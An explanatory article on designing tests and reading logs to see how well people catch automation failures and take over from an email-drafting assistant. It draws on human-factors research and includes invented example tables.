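Averaging over several failures hides how often people miss the first one. Suppose 34% of people catch the first failure and 80% catch each of the next four. The average is (34 + 4 × 80) / 5, or about 71%, which describes people who already know that something is wrong. That figure is useful for a system that will fail every week, but not for one that will fail once a year.

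If a test includes several failures, they should differ from one another. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that people who repeatedly meet the same few failures may become practised at handling them and learn to predict them.

A test that relies on first failures needs many people, because each person provides only one. The company can't have everyone try both levels for this step, so it has to stage the failure at one level for half the people and at the other level for the rest. If 50% catch it at one level and 70% at the other, the company needs about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With a smaller group, even a perfect result is weak evidence. If all 20 people in a group catch the failure, the true share who would miss it could still be as high as 14%.

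### What should count as a failure?

The company also has to decide which failures to simulate in the test. In 2024 a journal published 15 commentaries responding to *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, in which Skraaning and Jamieson argued that automation in laboratory experiments usually fails too simply, by losing a function suddenly and without explanation. Airline accidents are often more complicated. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, the automatic throttle was working as designed when it cut the engines' power, because an altimeter had given it a false height.

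Skraaning and Jamieson therefore distinguished several types of failure. In an elementary failure, the automation itself breaks. In a systemic failure, it works but acts on false data, conflicts with another automatic system or meets a situation outside its design. In an interaction breakdown, people can't tell what it is doing, for example because it has changed mode without their noticing. The company could stage one of each:

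- The assistant stops drafting replies.
- It writes fluent replies from last year's price list.
- It is still in holiday mode and sends replies that the owner expects to approve.

Endsley objected that this classification mixes causes with effects. For example, it counts switching a system off by accident as a human slip, although a badly designed control may have caused it. She also saw no evidence that people respond differently to each type. If they don't, a company could save money by staging only one type. But only testing several types can show this, so her objection is also a reason to compare them.

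She then defended the earlier experiments, which had found that more automation makes recovery harder. She argued that this effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that fail to find it don't refute it. She also pointed to real accidents with experienced crews. By her count, more than half of the 26 aviation accidents and incidents that Gawron lists involved people who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. The list shows that the problem occurs outside laboratories, but it can't show that the risk rises with automation, because it leaves out the flights on which crews recovered.

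Experiments usually scatter failures at random, a habit the psychologist Shayne Loft criticised and admitted to in his own research. Participants can then learn only how often the system fails, but in aviation and defence Loft had seen people learn the conditions under which it fails. An owner might learn that the assistant misreads scanned invoices, for example, and check only those. A test with random errors would underestimate this owner's ability to catch mistakes, so at least some staged failures should have a cause that people can discover.

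In another commentary, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed experiments on automated driving. Only two used systemic failures, which supports the complaint about narrow tests. But most used hidden or unexpected modes, so sudden loss of function was less dominant than Skraaning and Jamieson had suggested.

In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson said they had meant the classification to help people design experiments, not to explain accidents. They reworded the items that seemed to blame operators. They accepted that nobody had yet shown that the types affect people differently, and said they were testing this in a nuclear simulator. They noted that none of the commentaries had defended the usual laboratory failures as realistic.

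Endsley agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson, and against Wickens and colleagues, that a stuck valve was a fair failure to test in their study of nuclear crews. But she shared the earlier doubts about the small sample and the lack of surprise. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that they had added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They also reported that crews continued to differ widely in whether and when they closed the right valve. This variation shows that the task remained difficult, but it doesn't show that the fault still surprised the crews. The safest approach for a company's test is to analyse each person's first failure separately, whatever its type.

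### What the measures can and cannot show

The table defines seven measures, each with a weakness that can reverse its meaning.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Return-to-manual performance | Speed and accuracy after taking over, compared with the same person's manual results | A slow takeover may be a careful one |
| Situation-awareness probes | Share of correct answers about what is happening and what will happen next | The questions can interrupt the work or reveal what to watch |
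| NASA-TLX | Six ratings of workload, including frustration | The average can hide one extreme rating |
| Overrides | Actions the person cancels or replaces, divided by all the system's actions | Few overrides can mean good work or no checking |
| Reversals | Share of completed actions that the person undoes within a set time | Errors that nobody notices don't count |
| Level switches per hour | Changes of level, divided by hours of use | Some people simply switch more than others |
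| Time in automatic mode | Hours in the mode, divided by hours it was available | It falls both when the person leaves the mode and when the system does |

In the takeover studies, drivers given more time took over more slowly but better, so a test that measures speed should always measure quality too. Chiou and colleagues combined the two by adding ten seconds to an operator's time for each collision. The company could add an hour for each wrong price that reaches a customer.

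Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing the task, hiding the screen and asking questions. For the assistant, they might ask which customers are waiting for a refund and which letter will go out next. More evidence supports this method than most others, but pauses are awkward in realistic work. The nuclear crews instead answered a questionnaire after each scenario. Endsley objected that the crews might have worked out what had happened by then, so their answers could hide their earlier confusion.

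The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The frustration item covers feeling insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed. Researchers often reduce the six ratings to one score. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites a warning by Kosch and colleagues that this can obscure the individual factors, as in these invented ratings from 0 to 100:

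| | Drafts for approval | Sends unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 10 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 40 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 30 | 40 |
| Effort | 60 | 35 |
| Frustration | 10 | 85 |
| Average | 40 | 40 |

The frustration rating shows that people may soon abandon one of the two levels, though not why. The averages alone would make the levels look equally good. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, found severe problems in how human-computer interaction researchers apply the questionnaire. Comparing the same people's ratings on the same task is safer than treating any particular score as acceptable.

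An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing which actions were wrong. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 letters, ten of them wrong, and two owners each review all 100 and override eight. Both have an override rate of 8%, but one stopped eight wrong letters, while the other stopped one wrong letter and seven good ones. The company can tell the two owners apart by planting letters with known errors, as long as the mail server keeps those letters from being sent.

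The time limit for counting reversals should match how people work. If only reversals within five minutes of sending count, an owner who checks sent mail every evening would appear never to disagree with the assistant. Measuring the time from when the owner opens the letter solves this.

How often people switch autonomy levels partly reflects personal style. In the rescue-robot maze, people who switched often when only they could change the level also switched often when the software could change it too (r = .849). The number of switches had no significant link to performance. In a later experiment with a real robot, the correlation between people's switch counts in the two conditions was weaker and not statistically significant. A designer should therefore look for changes in each person's rate rather than compare everyone to one normal rate.

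More time in automatic mode isn't always better either. In the maze, when both the operator and the software could switch modes, people who spent more time in automatic navigation tended to have longer run times, including the penalty for collisions (r = .627).

### From a log pattern to a first correction

Logs are easy to collect over months, though they record what people did but not why. The table lists common patterns, the mismatch each most often suggests and a first correction to try. The last column gives another possible cause to rule out before making the correction.

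| Pattern in the log | Likely mismatch | First correction | Rule out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and system switch the level back and forth within seconds | The system changes the level at the wrong time | Keep the person's choice until the situation changes | A noisy reading near a threshold |
| The person approves within a second of each prompt | The level is too low for routine actions, so prompts pile up | Stop asking about reversible actions | The person read the draft before the prompt appeared |
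| Time in automatic mode falls steadily | The level leaves too much upkeep, or is too high for some of the work | Find out who ends each automatic period | A failing sensor or outdated data |
| The person reverses many actions of one type | The level is too high for that function | Make the system ask before those actions | One wrong rule that is easy to fix |
| The person overrides nothing, and planted errors get through | The level is too high for the attention people give it | Return part of the decision to the person | Planted errors that nobody could have spotted |
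| Work is poor just after a handover | The handover comes too late or without enough information | Warn earlier and summarise open work | The system hands back only the hardest cases |
| Questions wait for hours | The system asks when nobody is available | Ask earlier, or name a second person | Notifications that don't arrive |

The way people behave just after a system fails may not last. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, predicts that drivers will monitor the car more as soon as it fails, then gradually monitor it less as it works reliably again. A week of careful checking after a bad letter is therefore weak evidence that the owner will keep checking.

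### A worked log

The following log is invented. The assistant can send routine replies by itself for 40 hours a week. When automatic sending stops, the owner answers by hand until someone turns it back on.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of automatic sending | 36 | 32 | 27 | 22 |
| Share of available time | 90% | 80% | 68% | 55% |
| Times automatic sending stopped | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
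| Letters sent automatically | 180 | 160 | 135 | 110 |
| Letters the owner later corrected | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Each stop and restart is a change of level, so the rate rises from 0.1 switches an hour (4 / 40) to 0.5 (20 / 40). Given the steady fall in automatic time as well, it looks as if the owner is losing patience with an assistant that does too much. The obvious response is to make the assistant ask before it sends.

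The corrections don't fit that explanation. The owner corrected 9 of 180 letters in week 1 (5.0%) and 5 of 110 in week 12 (4.5%), so the letters were apparently no worse. The next step is to check whether the owner or the assistant stopped the automatic sending. Suppose the assistant made nine of the ten stops in week 12, because it shuts down whenever the price list expires and the supplier now changes prices more often. In that case, the owner never rejected automatic sending. Making the assistant ask before every letter would add to the work the owner already does by hand. A better fix is to let it keep answering delivery questions while it waits for new prices.

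If the owner had caused nine of the ten stops, the table would look the same, but the likely cause would be different. If four of those nine stops came within ten minutes after a correction, chance would be a poor explanation. The ten-minute periods after the five corrections cover at most 50 minutes of the 22 hours of automatic sending, or 3.8%, so chance alone would put about 0.3 of the nine stops in them. The company should check what the corrected letters had in common. If they all offered refunds, the assistant should ask before offering one and keep sending other letters without asking.

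The other five stops may have nothing to do with bad letters. Perhaps the owner writes to old customers personally on quiet afternoons, which is a sensible use of the switch and needs no correction. The log can't show the reason for these stops, but the owner can probably explain them in a minute.

Whichever correction it chooses, the company should change only one thing and predict the result. If expired price lists caused the stops, the assistant's own stops should fall almost at once and automatic time should climb back towards 90%. If the stops disappear but automatic time stays near 55%, the owner must be leaving automatic sending off for some other reason.
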